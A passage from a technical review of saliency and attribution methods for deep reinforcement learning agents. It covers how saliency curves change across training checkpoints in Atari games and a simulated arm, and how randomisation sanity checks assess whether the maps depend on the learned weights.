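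The checkpoints need to be close together while saliency is changing quickly. Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024), in *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, criticise earlier studies for taking fewer than a dozen measurements over all of training. Most of the change may come early, as it did in the Atari games studied in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so evenly spaced checkpoints can miss much of it. For an agent with memory, each state in the collection has to be a sequence of frames. Every checkpoint must process the sequence from the start, because a memory vector from one checkpoint may not work with another's weights.

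### Fixed states or the agent's own

If each checkpoint plays its own games, the states change along with the weights. Writing $A(\theta, X)$ for the average score of weights $\theta$ on states $X$, we can split the change between two checkpoints into two parts:

$$A(\theta_1, X_1) - A(\theta_0, X_0) = \big[A(\theta_1, X_0) - A(\theta_0, X_0)\big] + \big[A(\theta_1, X_1) - A(\theta_1, X_0)\big]$$

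The first bracket is the effect of the new weights on the old states. The second is the effect of moving to the new states with the weights held fixed. A fixed probe set measures only the first.

Suppose that the ball's saliency score is 3 when it is near the paddle and 1 otherwise, at both checkpoints. If the ball is near the paddle in 10% of the early agent's states and 40% of the later agent's, its average score rises from 1.2 to 1.8. The whole rise comes from the change in which states the agent visits, so the average over a fixed probe set would stay the same. The rising curve correctly describes what influences the agent during its own games, but it isn't evidence that the network has changed how it responds to the ball.

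A probe set has to contain the situations the researcher wants to study. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* used frames from a fully trained agent's game of Breakout, because early agents hardly ever dig a tunnel and their saliency on tunnels would otherwise be undefined. Beylier and colleagues mixed early and late play by taking three inputs from each of ten untrained and ten trained agents, then keeping 50 of the 60. A fixed set also helped them in Space Invaders, where agents sometimes settled on a poor policy of never shooting, so those agents' own games contained no shots to measure.

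To check this choice, they repeated the Breakout analysis with states generated afresh at each measurement. The curves followed the same overall course and ended at similar values. For DQN and QR-DQN, two of the four training algorithms, the amount of saliency on the ball and bricks differed between the two versions at around one million and four million steps. The general trend therefore seems reliable, but the height of a temporary peak may depend on which states are used.

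### When the scale of the output changes

Training often makes an agent more certain, which changes saliency scores even when the relative weight of the inputs stays the same. The two-input toy agent shows how large this effect can be. Its logit for moving right was $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$, and multiplying both weights by 4 gives $4x_1 + 2x_2$. The table compares the two versions at the observation (1, 1), listing the first input's score before the second's.

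| Quantity | Original weights | Weights times 4 | First input's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1.5 | 6 | |
| Probability of moving right | 0.818 | 0.998 | |
| Gradient of the logit | 1 and 0.5 | 4 and 2 | 67%, then 67% |
| Gradient of the probability | 0.149 and 0.075 | 0.0099 and 0.0049 | 67%, then 67% |
| Half the squared change in the logit, occlusion with 0 | 0.5 and 0.125 | 8 and 2 | 80%, then 80% |
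| Fall in the probability, occlusion with 0 | 0.195 and 0.087 | 0.117 and 0.016 | 69%, then 88% |

If the agent always takes the action with the higher logit, both versions play identically, but the logit gradient rises fourfold, the squared score rises sixteenfold, and the probability gradient falls about fifteenfold. The probability gradient falls because the slope $p(1-p)$ drops from 0.149 to 0.0025, which far outweighs the fourfold increase in the weights. The agent would seem much more sensitive to its inputs on a plot of either of the first two measures, and almost unresponsive to them on a plot of the third.

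For both gradients, the ratio between the inputs stays at 2 to 1. Group shares are therefore better for measuring which inputs gained influence relative to others, especially across checkpoints or algorithms whose outputs have different scales. But scale can still affect these shares. With occlusion, the first input's share of the effect on the probability rises from 69% to 88%. With three or more actions, even the shares of a probability gradient can shift, because scaling the logits changes the weight of each of the other actions in the gradient.

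Raw scores are the right choice for measuring the size of an effect, such as how far a flickering pixel would move the value estimate or the probability of an action. Shares don't show this, because they stay the same if the influence of every group doubles. An agent that presses the same button whatever is on the screen still has shares that add up to 100%, although they may describe only tiny changes in its logits.

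Plotting the total next to the shares reveals both cases. Another option is to divide the raw scores by the standard deviation of the output over the probe set. For the logit, multiplying all the weights by 4 multiplies both the scores and the standard deviation by 4, so their ratio stays the same. A real change in how strongly the output depends on one group can still show up in the ratio.

### From a few heatmaps to two hundred checkpoints

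Greydanus and colleagues compared saliency maps from different checkpoints by eye, using frames from games played by fully trained agents. In Breakout, saliency was spread over the screen early in training. Later, the policy map highlighted the ball and paddle, and the value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent digs its tunnel. Half-trained Space Invaders agents had high saliency on the shield above their ship and seemed to fire upwards without aiming. Fully trained agents appeared to aim at particular targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, saliency shifted only slightly towards the ball.

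These comparisons suggest an order of learning, but they use too few heatmaps to establish one. With ten million frames between checkpoints, they can't show whether the ball or the paddle became salient first. If each map has its own colour scale, an untrained network's weak, noisy scores can also look as strong as a trained network's.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the first detailed curves, also for Breakout. They trained six DQN agents for 200 epochs of 100,000 weight updates each and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. They took their probe frames from 2,000 frames of a trained agent's game, using 500 from early in the game and 500 from late in it. They computed LRP scores and, for the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, divided the object's average score per pixel by the average over the whole frame. This corrects for the object's area and for total relevance, which is larger for better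 agents because they predict higher Q-values.

The ball became prominent first, before the agents could play even moderately well. The paddle followed a few epochs later. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the ball is easier to learn about because its position directly predicts a point or a lost life, whereas the paddle affects rewards only later, by keeping the ball in play. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at about epoch 80. Because every checkpoint was tested on the same frames, the rise can't be due to tunnels becoming more common.

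The agents also became more selective about when their actions mattered. Lapuschkin and colleagues measured the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values, as a fraction of the highest. After two epochs, this gap fluctuated strongly throughout the game. After 200 epochs, it was close to zero except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act.

Relevance also developed differently in other network designs. An older design with two convolutional layers (which detect local patterns in the image) instead of three picked out the ball and paddle about five epochs later, but eventually put more relevance on the tunnel. Another design kept all three convolutional layers but had one layer after them instead of two. It picked out the ball and paddle very early, never shifted to the tunnel, and returned the ball only about three times out of four. This fits the idea that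 the early layers find objects and the later ones develop a strategy. But the older design also had fewer units in its layers, so depth was not the only difference. An agent that often misses the ball also gets less practice with tunnels, which could explain why the other design never shifted to them.

DQN agents store past steps of play in a replay memory and train on random samples from it. The size of this memory also affected how relevance shifted to the tunnel. With room for five million steps instead of 50,000, the shift came later, was more abrupt and went further. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the delay to the many short, poorly played early games that remain in a large memory.

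The tunnel result depends on the saliency method. When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, saliency was high around the ball and absent from the tunnel at every stage of training. Gradients measure the effect of small changes, so they can miss something that contributes to a high Q-value but would matter little if it changed slightly. For the first layer, the LRP analysis used a rule that distributes relevance in proportion to the squared weights alone, so that black pixels can receive some. But each first-layer unit covers 8 by 8 pixels, so relevance from neighbouring bricks can end up on the empty tunnel.

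### Becoming more like human gaze

Researchers can also plot how closely whole saliency maps match an outside standard over training. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the gaze of expert human players as that standard. They trained agents on six Atari games with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that adjusts the policy in limited steps. For each game, they used the blur method to compute saliency maps for every checkpoint on the same 100 images from a trained agent's play. They scaled each map to sum to 1, which removes differences in overall magnitude, and averaged the maps of five agents.

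The human maps came from a separate network that predicts where people look, because the players had not seen the agents' images. On recorded games, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with real gaze. The correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. About half of the final correlation was therefore already present in the untrained networks, which responded to visually striking parts of the image.

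Guo and colleagues also found that the similarity between agents' saliency maps and human gaze rose and fell with the game score. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation averaged 0.813 in the five games where agents scored any points. The average correlation with the score was only 0.404 for similarity to a map of motion, and −0.258 for similarity to a map of contrast and colour. These comparisons make it less likely that just any change in the saliency maps would have tracked the score equally well.

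Guo and colleagues claim too much when they call changes in similarity "reliable predictors of performance change", because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated over the checkpoints, whether or not they are connected. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would be a better test, though ten checkpoints provide little data for it. Similarity also changed differently across games, falling before it rose in Ms. Pac-Man and rising in Montezuma's Revenge even though the agents never scored a point.

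Their comparison of finished agents from several other algorithms is better evidence, because it does not rely on a shared trend over time. Similarity and score had an average correlation of 0.631 across five games. More human-like maps may still be a result of good play rather than a cause. One could test this by training agents to match human gaze and seeing whether they learn faster.

### Four algorithms in Breakout

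Beylier and colleagues went further by linking saliency curves to tests of behaviour. In their Atari experiments, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms: A2C and PPO, which learn a policy and a value estimate, and DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values. QR-DQN predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. All the agents had the same convolutional network. The curves show each object's share of the agent's attention profile, which is the weighted sum of LRP scores from the last hidden layer.

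In Breakout, saliency first moved from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms, before the agents' scores improved noticeably. This agrees with the early rise in the ball's saliency in Lapuschkin and colleagues' curves. A network can apparently learn which objects predict reward before it can use them to play well.

Later in training, the bricks' share of saliency rose again to about 60% in DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at around 20% in A2C and PPO agents. Scores do not explain the difference, because QR-DQN reached about 400 points, as A2C and PPO did, while DQN levelled off at about 200. The wall's large area can't explain it either, since all the agents saw the same wall. In all four games, the final profiles differed more between algorithms than between agents of the same algorithm.

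To test whether the bricks' share reflected a real dependence, Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in reward,

$$\Delta r = \frac{r_{\text{changed}} - r_{\text{original}}}{r_{\text{original}}}$$

where −1 means a complete loss of reward and 0 means no effect. They repeated this every million steps. For DQN and QR-DQN, $\Delta r$ came close to −1. For A2C and PPO, it stayed near 0. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above it, which changed a similar number of pixels, and no algorithm suffered.

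This is much better evidence than a heatmap, because the saliency curves distinguished the two pairs of algorithms, the recolouring confirmed the distinction, and the control makes it unlikely that DQN agents fail whenever the screen changes. The test does not show what the agents used the bricks for. They might have been aiming at particular bricks, or the new colour might have disrupted network units that also help to track the ball.

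The choice of colour may matter as well. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained 247 agents to point at or track objects in grey images, giving each agent a different combination of brightness levels. Agents trained on black objects against a black background did best in training, but even slight changes in brightness ruined their pointing. Agents were more robust to changes that kept the parts of the scene in the same order of brightness. The Atari agents also receive grey images, so another colour for the bricks might have done more or less damage.

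Beylier and colleagues suspected that replay memory caused the bricks' high saliency. DQN and QR-DQN can train on the same stored step many times, which could amplify rare but informative events, such as unusual patterns of bricks. They tested three agents at each of four memory sizes (100, 1,000, 100,000 and one million steps). The bricks' share of saliency was about 25% with small memories and about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, even when compared with agents that had similar scores. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, so something else must also contribute.

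This experiment changed only the size of the memory, so it supports a causal claim better than the comparison between algorithms, which also differed in settings such as the learning rate. But it does not show that rare events are the reason, because a small memory also keeps the training data closer to the agent's current play, as in A2C and PPO, which alone could produce the effect.

Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and the blur method all reproduced the bricks' high share of saliency in DQN and QR-DQN agents and the general shape of the curves. The exact shares varied, and SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a high share in A2C and PPO agents. Beylier and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's blurry maps spread saliency from the ball and score display onto the bricks. They applied all three methods to the last hidden layer rather than the output, so the maps can include information that the network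 represents but does not use to choose an action. The recolouring test is more informative here than agreement between the methods.

### Rewards and ball choice in Pong

To study the effect of rewards, Beylier and colleagues built three versions of Pong.

| Version | Second ball | Reward for the second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none |
| Distractor | bounces off both paddles | none |
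| Dual | bounces off the agent's paddle, passes through the opponent's | +1 for a return, −1 for a miss |

They followed ten A2C agents per version through training. Saliency rose first on the displayed scores, then on the balls, then on the opponent's paddle and finally on the agent's own paddle, at which point play also improved. In their 2024 experiment, Beylier and colleagues had found a similar late rise for the agent's paddle using 150 frames from the agent's own games, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the fixed probe set.

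At the end of training, saliency was higher on the first ball in the distractor version and on the second ball in the dual version. To test whether behaviour matched saliency, Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents per version 100 trials each in which both balls arrived at once, too far apart for the paddle to reach both. The agents more often went for the ball with higher saliency. Agents from the distractor version still sometimes went for the worthless second ball, which had also kept some saliency.

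The last finding is the most useful because the rewards suggest which ball agents would prefer, but not that they would keep responding to a ball that never earned them anything. Colour does not explain the preferences in saliency, because the pattern stayed the same in new agents trained with the two balls' colours swapped. The effect of reward is harder to isolate, because the second ball also moves differently in the distractor and dual versions, passing through the opponent in only one of them.

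The other saliency methods indicated the same preferred ball, though the difference was clearer with LRP. They also gave the agent's displayed score a higher share of saliency than LRP did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that when the paddle is near the top wall, these methods' less precise maps may attribute some of the paddle's saliency to the nearby score.

Further experiments with Pong show that an object's appearance can affect its curve. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball but not the paddles, the ball's share was already higher before training began, so this difference cannot come from learning. The paddles' shares then fell during training, whereas they rose slightly in the normal game. Training also took about two million steps instead of three. The agents may have adopted a different strategy, but it is hard to separate what they learned from the method's response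 to size.

Changing speed is a cleaner test because individual frames still look much the same. With a faster ball and a normal-speed paddle, the agent's own paddle gained saliency and eventually became more salient than the opponent's. Training took about four million steps instead of three million. A fast ball leaves less room for error, so the paddle's position plausibly matters more. Each condition had only three agents.

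### Vision and joint readings in a simulated arm

In the third set of experiments, PPO agents controlled a simulated human arm with 26 muscles, using camera images and proprioception (the body's readings of its own joints and muscles). In one task, the arm had to reach a joystick and use it to park a remote-controlled car. Proprioception gained saliency at first, while rewards came mainly from moving the hand towards the joystick. Vision gained saliency later, when rewards depended on steering the car into its space.

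In the other task, a screen showed a colour and the arm had to press the matching button out of four. Vision gained saliency as the agents improved, but proprioception still had the larger share. More detailed curves for both tasks showed saliency moving from joint accelerations to joint velocities. Since joint readings are enough to locate fixed buttons, Beylier and colleagues asked whether agents would use the buttons' appearance more if the buttons moved.

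Beylier and colleagues trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres at random. After 50 million steps, the buttons had significantly more saliency in the agents trained with shifting buttons (p = 0.009, Cohen's d = −1.31). Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages in units of their standard deviation, so this is a large effect. It is negative because the shifting group's average is subtracted from the fixed group's. Beylier and colleagues call their test a paired t-test, but the p-value matches an unpaired test with this effect size and ten agents per group. An unpaired test is appropriate because the agents were trained separately.

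However, the second group never learned the task properly. It scored an average of −4.5, compared with 76.4 for the first group. The extra saliency may show that agents look for buttons when their positions vary, as Beylier and colleagues propose. It may also be typical of agents that are still early in learning, or that spend longer searching for a button. Because both groups were measured on the same fixed probe set, the extra saliency is not simply an effect of what each group saw during measurement, but the difference in skill could still explain it.

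Comparing checkpoints with equal performance would help, if the moving-button agents can reach that level. Hiding or moving the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones would be a more direct test. If the agents keep reaching for the old positions, they depend on joint readings and habit rather than on seeing the buttons. When Beylier and colleagues repeated the saliency comparison with gradients, the moving-button group again had a higher average, but the difference was not statistically conclusive. The evidence for overfitting to joint readings is therefore weaker than the evidence that DQN depends on bricks.

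### Curiosity, early checkpoints and language models

Some agents earn rewards for exploring as well as for succeeding. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Pandev, 2025) compared five agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. Three of them received curiosity rewards. One of these, ICM, earned more when it predicted the next observation badly, which encouraged it to seek unfamiliar situations. Pandev compared maps from LRP and Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps from a convolutional layer, at five checkpoints over one million steps.

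In ICM's maps, saliency gradually moved to platform edges and collectable objects, whereas DQN's stayed scattered. Pandev concludes that curiosity leads to broader and more adaptable attention, but the design cannot support this. DQN had barely learned the game, so the difference may only reflect how well each agent played. Pandev also reports no repeated training runs or error bars, judges the development of the maps by eye, and announces a measure of how fast attention changes but gives no figures for it. Pandev describes DQN's saliency as broad and diffuse, yet its Grad-CAM maps cover the smallest part of the image, 28.1%, compared with 37.6% for ICM.

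*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) examined an agent that controls industrial air compressors. After five training iterations, the setting of one compressor had the most influence on the agent's decisions. In the fully trained agent, air pressure and the first forecast value mattered most. The study concludes that attributions are informative only once an agent is reasonably competent. That is good advice for someone who wants to learn how to run compressors. But the early ranking may accurately describe a bad controller, and the change in ranking is useful to someone studying how the agent learns.

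*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied the same procedure to a language model, Olmo-3-7B-Think. It collected cases in which an early checkpoint failed to follow instructions, then measured which parts of the prompt influenced the same choices between words at later checkpoints. It covered eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers), one from after training on preferences between answers, and three from a final stage of reinforcement learning. These attributions changed most during supervised fine-tuning and only modestly during reinforcement learning.

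Choosing cases by their failure at an early checkpoint creates a bias, though. Some of those failures were probably so narrow that almost any further training would have turned them into successes, so part of the later improvement comes from the selection. Adding cases in which the early checkpoint succeeded would show how much attribution changes when there was no failure to correct.

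## Comparing a trained agent with a randomly initialised one

A saliency map that explains what an agent learned must change when random numbers replace the trained weights. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that outlines objects without using any trained network, is an extreme example of a method that fails this test. On a Breakout frame, it would outline the ball, paddle and bricks. The result would look like a sensible saliency map, but it would be identical for an expert agent and an untrained one.

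### Randomising weights and shuffling labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, built a test for image classifiers on this premise. They randomised the weights of the output layer, then those of each layer below in turn, until the whole network was random, and drew a new map after each step. For Inception v3, a large photograph classifier, this took 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depends on.

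They compared each new map with the original using several measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels, and they computed it with and without the signs of the scores. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two maps by their average, spread and pattern. The last measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map. When Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero. This result gives a baseline for unrelated maps, but it doesn't establish how low a good method should score after randomisation.

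A separate test trains a second network on shuffled labels, so a picture of a 3 may be labelled a 7. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels, although they performed no better than chance on new images. A map that reflects the relationship between images and labels should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels. Agents have no labels, but a researcher could shuffle the rewards among the steps of play instead. Training would still change the agent's weights, but the rewards would no longer depend on its actions.

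### Which maps changed

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights were randomised. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each hidden layer on the way back to the input, which gives cleaner pictures. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a hand X-ray, using a network trained to estimate a child's age from the bones and a copy with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

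With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of the photographed bird remained visible after many layers had random weights. The rank correlation also stayed high when signs were ignored, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

The multiplication by the input explains this. Suppose a pixel has brightness $X$, and its gradients in the trained and random networks, $G$ and $G'$, are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The signed scores $XG$ and $XG'$ are then uncorrelated. But their absolute values share the factor $X$, and their ordinary correlation over the image is

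$$\frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\mathbb{E}[X^2] - \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}[X]^2}$$

If 5% of the pixels have brightness 1 and the rest are black, this correlation is 0.62, even though the networks have nothing in common. The black pixels score zero in both maps, and the bright ones usually don't.

Adebayo and colleagues first reported similarities between trained and random networks in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Sundararajan and Taly replied in a note about that paper (2018) that integrated gradients does distinguish the two networks if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. A researcher who takes absolute values before summing an object's scores therefore discards the signs, which change most between the networks.

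In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) tested the explanation by computing integrated gradients without the final multiplication. On Inception, these maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their SSIM was almost half that of the usual version. With a language model that classified film reviews, both versions changed immediately. The researchers had summed the signed scores of the numbers that represent each word, so the positive and negative scores largely cancelled. They recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication, which is easy to do for an Atari agent too.

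### How a random network finds edges

A random network can highlight objects even without multiplication by the input. Adebayo and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single convolutional layer. It applies the same small filter at every position, sets negative results to zero, and adds up the rest. For a 3-by-3 filter $w$, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

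up to the orientation of the filter, where $a$ is 1 for a unit with a positive result and 0 otherwise. The gradient at a pixel therefore depends only on which nearby units are active. In a region of uniform brightness, all of them are in the same state, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some units may switch on or off, and the gradient changes.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose the brightness along the row is 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, and the random filter has weights 1, −3 and 1.5. Each unit inside the darker half computes 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5, and each unit inside the brighter half computes −1, so all of these are inactive. The unit centred on the last dark pixel computes 1 − 3 + 3 = 1 and is the only active one. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is zero except at the three pixels around the edge, where it is 1, −3 and 1.5. Another random filter would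 give different values there. Some filters, such as one with only positive weights, would not reveal the edge because every unit stays active.

Adebayo and colleagues only tentatively extend the argument to networks with many layers. But the balls, paddles and bricks of Atari games have sharp outlines on plain backgrounds, so an untrained convolutional agent may well have higher saliency around them than elsewhere.

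### The test on Atari agents

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* applied the test to perturbation methods, which Adebayo and colleagues had hardly covered. Huber, Limmer and André used the same DQN agents and four games as in their insertion tests, with 1,000 states per game as before. They randomised the layers cumulatively from the output downwards and compared the new maps with the originals for occlusion, Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They also compared each original map with the new map multiplied by −1 and kept the higher similarity, so a method could not pass just by reversing every sign.

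Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in earlier tests on image classifiers. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when only the output layer had random weights, even though this layer computes the action values from the network's internal description of the screen. Replacing the blur with black made little difference. Keeping the blur but measuring the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change in all Q-values, made the maps depend much more on the output layer.

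The formula explains why. The last hidden layer holds a list of numbers $h$, and the output layer computes the Q-values as $Wh + b$. If blurring a region changes the hidden layer by $\Delta h$, the blur method's score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert W\,\Delta h\rVert^2$$

When the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the average score for $n$ actions is

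$$\mathbb{E}[S] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n\,\sigma^2\,\lVert \Delta h\rVert^2$$

So the map mostly shows how much each region disturbs the hidden layer, and the weights below that layer are still the trained ones. Summing over more actions brings each score closer to this average.

Suppose an agent has two hidden units, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Blurring the ball lowers $h_1$ by 2, and blurring the paddle lowers $h_2$ by 2. In the trained agent, the Q-values are $h_1 - h_2$ for right and $h_1 + h_2$ for left. With random output weights, they become $-h_1 - h_2$ for right and $h_1 - h_2$ for left.

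| Blurred region | All actions, trained | All actions, random output | Right only, trained | Right only, random output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Paddle | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Empty area | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared score gives the same map before and after training, while the two maps for the action "right" are uncorrelated. With most random initial weights, the squared-score maps would match less exactly. Painting regions black changes $\Delta h$, but the score still squares the effects on all actions and adds them up, so the problem remains.

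The blur maps still reflect learning, because the hidden layer has learned which things on the screen to represent, but they don't show well how the agent uses that information to choose between actions. Greydanus and colleagues applied the same formula to logits, so their policy maps probably have this weakness too. The output weights should have more effect on their value maps, because each one involves only one output.

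LIME was the other exception, but only on the HOG measure. LIME divides the image into patches and gives every pixel in a patch the same score. The patch borders stay in place whatever the weights are, and HOG detects borders. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found the same effect in two image classifiers, where LIME and a similar method, KernelSHAP, kept a HOG correlation of about 0.86 after randomisation, although the rank correlation was low.

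### How noise can pass the test

The choice of similarity measure can also favour a bad method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, start from the formula for SSIM between two patches $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{k + 2\,m_A m_B}{k + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{q + 2c}{q + v_A + v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's average, $v$ its variance, $c$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k$ and $q$ are small constants. If a method produces fresh random numbers each time, the covariance is about zero, and so are the SSIM and the rank correlation. The method therefore gets a nearly perfect result on either measure, although its maps contain no information.

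This matters for gradients, because the gradients of deep networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the most salient regions of photographs with blurred copies and measured how much the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did worse than gradient methods in the randomisation test but clearly better in the occlusion test. The occlusion test is flawed too, because it uses unnatural images, but the disagreement suggests that a larger change after randomisation does not mean a better map. Lapuschkin and colleagues and Beylier and colleagues used LRP to produce their detailed training curves, so ranking methods by the randomisation test would unfairly count against those curves.

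Preprocessing can also change the result. Scaling each map by its lowest and highest scores makes the comparison depend on two extreme pixels. Binder and colleagues instead divide by the root mean square of the scores, which every pixel affects.

### When the right map looks like a random one

The trained and random networks' maps may also be similar because the object that determines the correct answer is the most conspicuous thing in the image. If the image is a handwritten digit on a black background, a random network's map may highlight the digit because of its edges, and a trained network's map should highlight it because the label depends on it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this makes the choice of task a confounder, because the task affects both what the network learns and what the images contain.

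They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what is visible. In one, a network had to decide whether the lower half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify either the digit or the added shape. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. A third task paired two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Maps from guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant part in the trained networks and differed visibly from the random networks' maps. The evidence is a set of example images judged by eye, but it shows that guided backpropagation can respond to learning, which the original test seemed to rule out.

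In Breakout and Pong, the objects that matter are also the most conspicuous, so even a good saliency method could produce similar maps for trained and untrained agents. A better task for the test includes something conspicuous but useless. Greydanus and colleagues showed their control agents random hint pixels, and Beylier and colleagues used a distractor version of Pong with a second ball that never earns a reward. Saliency on these features should be lower in trained agents than in randomly initialised ones, at least relative to the useful objects.

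The outcome also depends on how much the network has learned. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compared two classifiers of the same design, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on a large photograph collection. Randomisation degraded the pretrained network's maps more. A small change in the maps may therefore reflect a poorly trained network rather than a poor saliency method, especially at early checkpoints.

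### What survives when only the top layers are random

Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers do not respond to a region, such as a plain stretch of grass, the output cannot depend on it, whatever the weights above. A faithful map must therefore leave the grass blank before and after the randomisation. Binder and colleagues confirmed this for VGG-16, a common image classifier. With random weights above the twelfth layer, LRP maps still highlighted a golf ball and flagstick and left the grass and a lake mostly blank.

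Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain strong when the layers above are randomised. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. According to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive, random weights give the weaker group at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit in the next layer. The regions that activated the trained lower layers most will therefore probably still stand out. In networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input directly to a later layer, even the outputs may stay similar. Binder and colleagues found that one such network's scores for 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores after they randomised a layer. A good saliency map should then remain similar too.

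The blur method's maps stayed the same partly because the hidden layer had not changed, which the formula correctly reflects. The maps would be unfaithful only if a researcher presented them as explaining why the agent chose one action over another. The comparison with the single-action version is still useful because the images, agents and type of blur were the same, and the formula predicts the difference.

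Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) partly follows this advice, citing the objections and using the test only alongside other evidence.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One, Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test"), reduces noise by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each image, and randomises from the input upwards. Gradient maps then stayed more similar after randomisation, as expected if noise had helped them in the original test. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

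Efficient MPRT does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures how much the complexity of the map rises:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat e$ is the map of the random network, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many values. This version ranked guided backpropagation above plain gradients, the reverse of the original finding.

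Hedström and colleagues also checked how consistent each test was when they added small or large disturbances to the images and networks. In all 16 comparisons, at least one of the new versions was more reliable than the original, though often by a small margin. The highest score was 0.74 out of a possible 1. Every saliency method's output changed to some degree under randomisation, so all the methods passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no.

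Efficient MPRT has a serious drawback for agents, because its histogram does not record where the saliency scores are. If saliency moved from the ball to a paddle of the same size, with the same scores, the entropy would not change. Comparing each object's share of saliency before and after full randomisation would detect the move, and averaging over many states would reduce the noise.

Passing any of these tests shows only that a map depends on the weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. A gradient map shifted ten pixels to the right would pass the original test as well as the correct map, even though it would place the ball's saliency on an empty part of the screen.

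### The untrained checkpoint as a baseline

A training curve usually begins with a randomly initialised network, the checkpoint $\theta_0$. Random weights also respond to the screen, so this network's saliency map is not blank. In Guo and colleagues' study, about half of the final similarity between agents' maps and human gaze was already present before training. If the ball has 15% of the saliency at the start and 20% at the end, the final 20% is not all due to learning, because the architecture and saliency method gave the ball 15% before the agent had any experience of the game.

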